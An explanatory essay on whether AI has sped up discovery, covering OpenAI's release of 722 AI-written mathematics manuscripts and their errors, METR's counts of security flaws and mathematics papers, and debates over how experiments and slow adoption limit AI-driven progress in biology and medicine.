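OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. The manuscripts include claims to have settled famous questions, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s.

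OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Reports differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which relies on Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

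These 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, but they are only the ones in which someone found a problem soon after publication. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without that list, people outside the company can't tell which kinds of problem the model is bad at.

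A Lean proof does not remove every doubt either. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. If so, the result stands, but the paper presents a different argument from the one the computer checked.

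Some of the manuscripts are also hard to understand. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an essay republished as Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?* that a senior colleague had found a paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible. She argues that the final test of the results is whether mathematicians accept them after proper study. This could take years, so the number of new theorems that people understand may grow much more slowly than the number of proofs. The delay may not slow the machines, because a later model could use a correct Lean proof that nobody has read.

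### Whether the ideas are new

Solving an open problem doesn't always take a new idea, since a long proof could be a clever arrangement of known methods. There is some evidence that AI has gone further. Quanta Magazine describes an AI result based on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Mathematicians usually hope a good idea will lead to further solutions like these, and they make the result hard to dismiss as a lucky search.

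How much people contributed is harder to establish. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs for a set of results in August, but not the mathematical arguments. Even when people give a model only a generic instruction, they can contribute expertise by choosing the problems, training the model and checking its work.

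The model behind the October manuscripts may also have chosen some of its own questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that the company did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did choose them, that would be better evidence of inventiveness than a high score on problems that people chose.

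On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method. Two of the three specialists checking the proof, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. The claim bears on the older argument about hard problems and self-improvement. If the proof is correct, some problems are easier than experts had assumed, and an AI model will have discovered this. But an algorithm can avoid exponential growth and still be much too slow to use.

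The company also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, and five physicists are deciding what to do with it. The claim is not evidence of anything until others can read the proof.

### Counting discoveries

A few spectacular results don't show that a whole field is moving faster. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) therefore looks for a change of pace around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

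| What METR counted | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
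| Gain in strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No acceleration |

The increase is sharpest in computer security. At the rate shown in the table, people and AI systems are finding flaws in OpenSSL about 11 times as fast as in 2025, and METR could confirm that AI played a part in 18 of the 39 flaws. But many of the new flaws are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws with an AI label have the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, disclosed flaws rose by 45 percent from one half-year to the next, while flaws that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10 percent. That gap may narrow, since attackers often exploit flaws months or years after disclosure.

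METR thinks mathematical discovery has probably accelerated but finds it hard to say by how much. Because paper counts measure activity more than progress, METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them, and found three that someone had solved with AI in 2026. That is a small number, but METR published its note in August, before most of the results from OpenAI's unreleased model.

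Other sciences have no comparable lists, and the number of papers can be a misleading measure of new ideas there too. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of preprints on arXiv grew fastest in AI, where titles and abstracts also became more alike. Papers did not contain more figures or theorems than before, and mathematical theorems did not contain fewer errors. He suggests that the biggest effect of language models on academic research so far may be more research about language models. His data end before the summer of 2026, so they miss the recent mathematical results.

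### The puzzle of the missing optimisations

METR's most surprising finding is that none of the seven long-running efforts it followed to make programs or methods more efficient showed a clear acceleration. These included Stockfish, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train an image-recognition model quickly, and the search for faster ways to multiply large matrices. An AI system had cut the record in the image contest by about 23 percent, but people had made comparable gains before.

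In the public record, the acceleration appears in security and mathematics rather than in improving algorithms. This does not fit a simple distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. We would expect algorithms to accelerate first, because improving them is the narrow capability that drives recursive self-improvement and a computer can easily check the results. Easy checking evidently helps, but it can't fully explain where the acceleration has appeared.

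METR suggests several other explanations. People may have spent much more money on finding security flaws, models may be better suited to some kinds of problem, and AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. METR's later examination of Anthropic makes secrecy more plausible, because it found that the pace of improvement had doubled, which outsiders could not have seen clearly.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, however, because anyone can contribute to it. Programmers have been improving it for more than a decade and have presumably found most of the easy gains. By contrast, a large program can contain thousands of flaws that nobody has looked for, and mathematicians have written down many problems that they then ignored. So far, AI may have accelerated discovery most where there were many questions that people could have answered but never had time for. If so, there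 would be a burst of results followed by a slowdown, unless better models keep making it possible to answer harder questions.

### Discoveries that need experiments

None of these fields depends on experiments in the physical world. Dario Amodei considered fields that do in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, and asking how much more we would get from a little more of it if everything else stayed the same. He called this the marginal returns to intelligence.

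Amodei described five things that limit these returns. Experiments take time because cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Some fields lack data, and particle physicists, for instance, can't deduce measurements that no accelerator has made. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable for any mind. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow even good ideas. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

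Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Experiments would still take time, and researchers would have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they could not deduce. His forecast is extremely optimistic by ordinary standards, but a tenfold speed-up is much more modest than practically unlimited ideas.

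His main reason for expecting as much as tenfold is that a small number of discoveries, such as new tools for reading and editing genes, have driven most of the progress in biology. He thinks more and better researchers could have made many of these discoveries sooner. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. They had known about it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise what they could do with it.

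But biologists spent some of those 25 years on experiments. After they found unexplained repeats in bacterial DNA, it took until 2007 for a laboratory to show that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses. Others then had to work out how the system cuts DNA. A much cleverer biologist might have guessed sooner what to test, but would still have had to test it. The example supports a large speed-up but doesn't show that thinking was the only thing missing.

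Suppose a research programme takes ten years, divided into ten rounds of six months of thinking and six months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the programme still takes five years. To finish in one year, a tenfold speed-up, researchers would also have to cut the rounds of experiments from ten to two or run each experiment five times as fast. Faster thinking alone could only double the pace, so Amodei's forecast depends on AI also reducing the time spent on experiments.

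### How quickly people could use the ideas

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. New methods can arrive quickly, but people and organisations take years to change how they work. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factories had to change their layout and organisation before they could benefit much.

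"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people have good reason to adopt AI slowly in risky fields. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers examined it in a hospital. Doctors could discover this only by comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients, and they would need to do the same with a more intelligent tool before they could trust it.

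Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about how AI is used, which is a separate question from how many ideas it can produce. An AI could design a thousand excellent drugs while regulators approved ten. But in medicine and engineering, people also learn from using new inventions. Doctors discover a drug's rarer side effects only after many people have taken it, and engineers learn from bridges and aircraft that fail. In such fields, slow adoption also slows the development of new ideas.

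Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for fields in which machines can check and use the results themselves. An AI can build on a proof without anyone having to reorganise a factory first, and AI companies adopted coding agents within months. So Narayanan and Kapoor are quite possibly right about hospitals and wrong about AI research, the uneven outcome that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

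The usual reply is that a more intelligent researcher needs fewer experiments. Amodei expected AI to get around many of the obstacles over time, for example by developing cell models, animal models or simulations that better predict how a drug will act in people. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, a company would need two trials for each approved drug instead of ten, and could bring five times as many drugs to patients with the same trial budget.

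But each successful drug would still spend as long in trials as before, so patients would get more new treatments but wouldn't get any particular one sooner. Researchers can run thousands of experiments at the same time, but not when the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Good simulations also need data. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. Few other areas of biology have a dataset as large and reliable. An AI could plan the measurements needed to build one and run them in automated laboratories, probably in much less than half a century, but it couldn't rely on simulations instead until those measurements were made.

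The hardest cases are those with slow outcomes. A six-month trial can't show that a treatment adds ten healthy years to a person's life. Researchers can run a shorter trial if an early sign reliably predicts the final result, as blood pressure helps predict strokes. A more intelligent machine might well find better early signs, but someone would have to follow patients for years to confirm that those signs predict the result.
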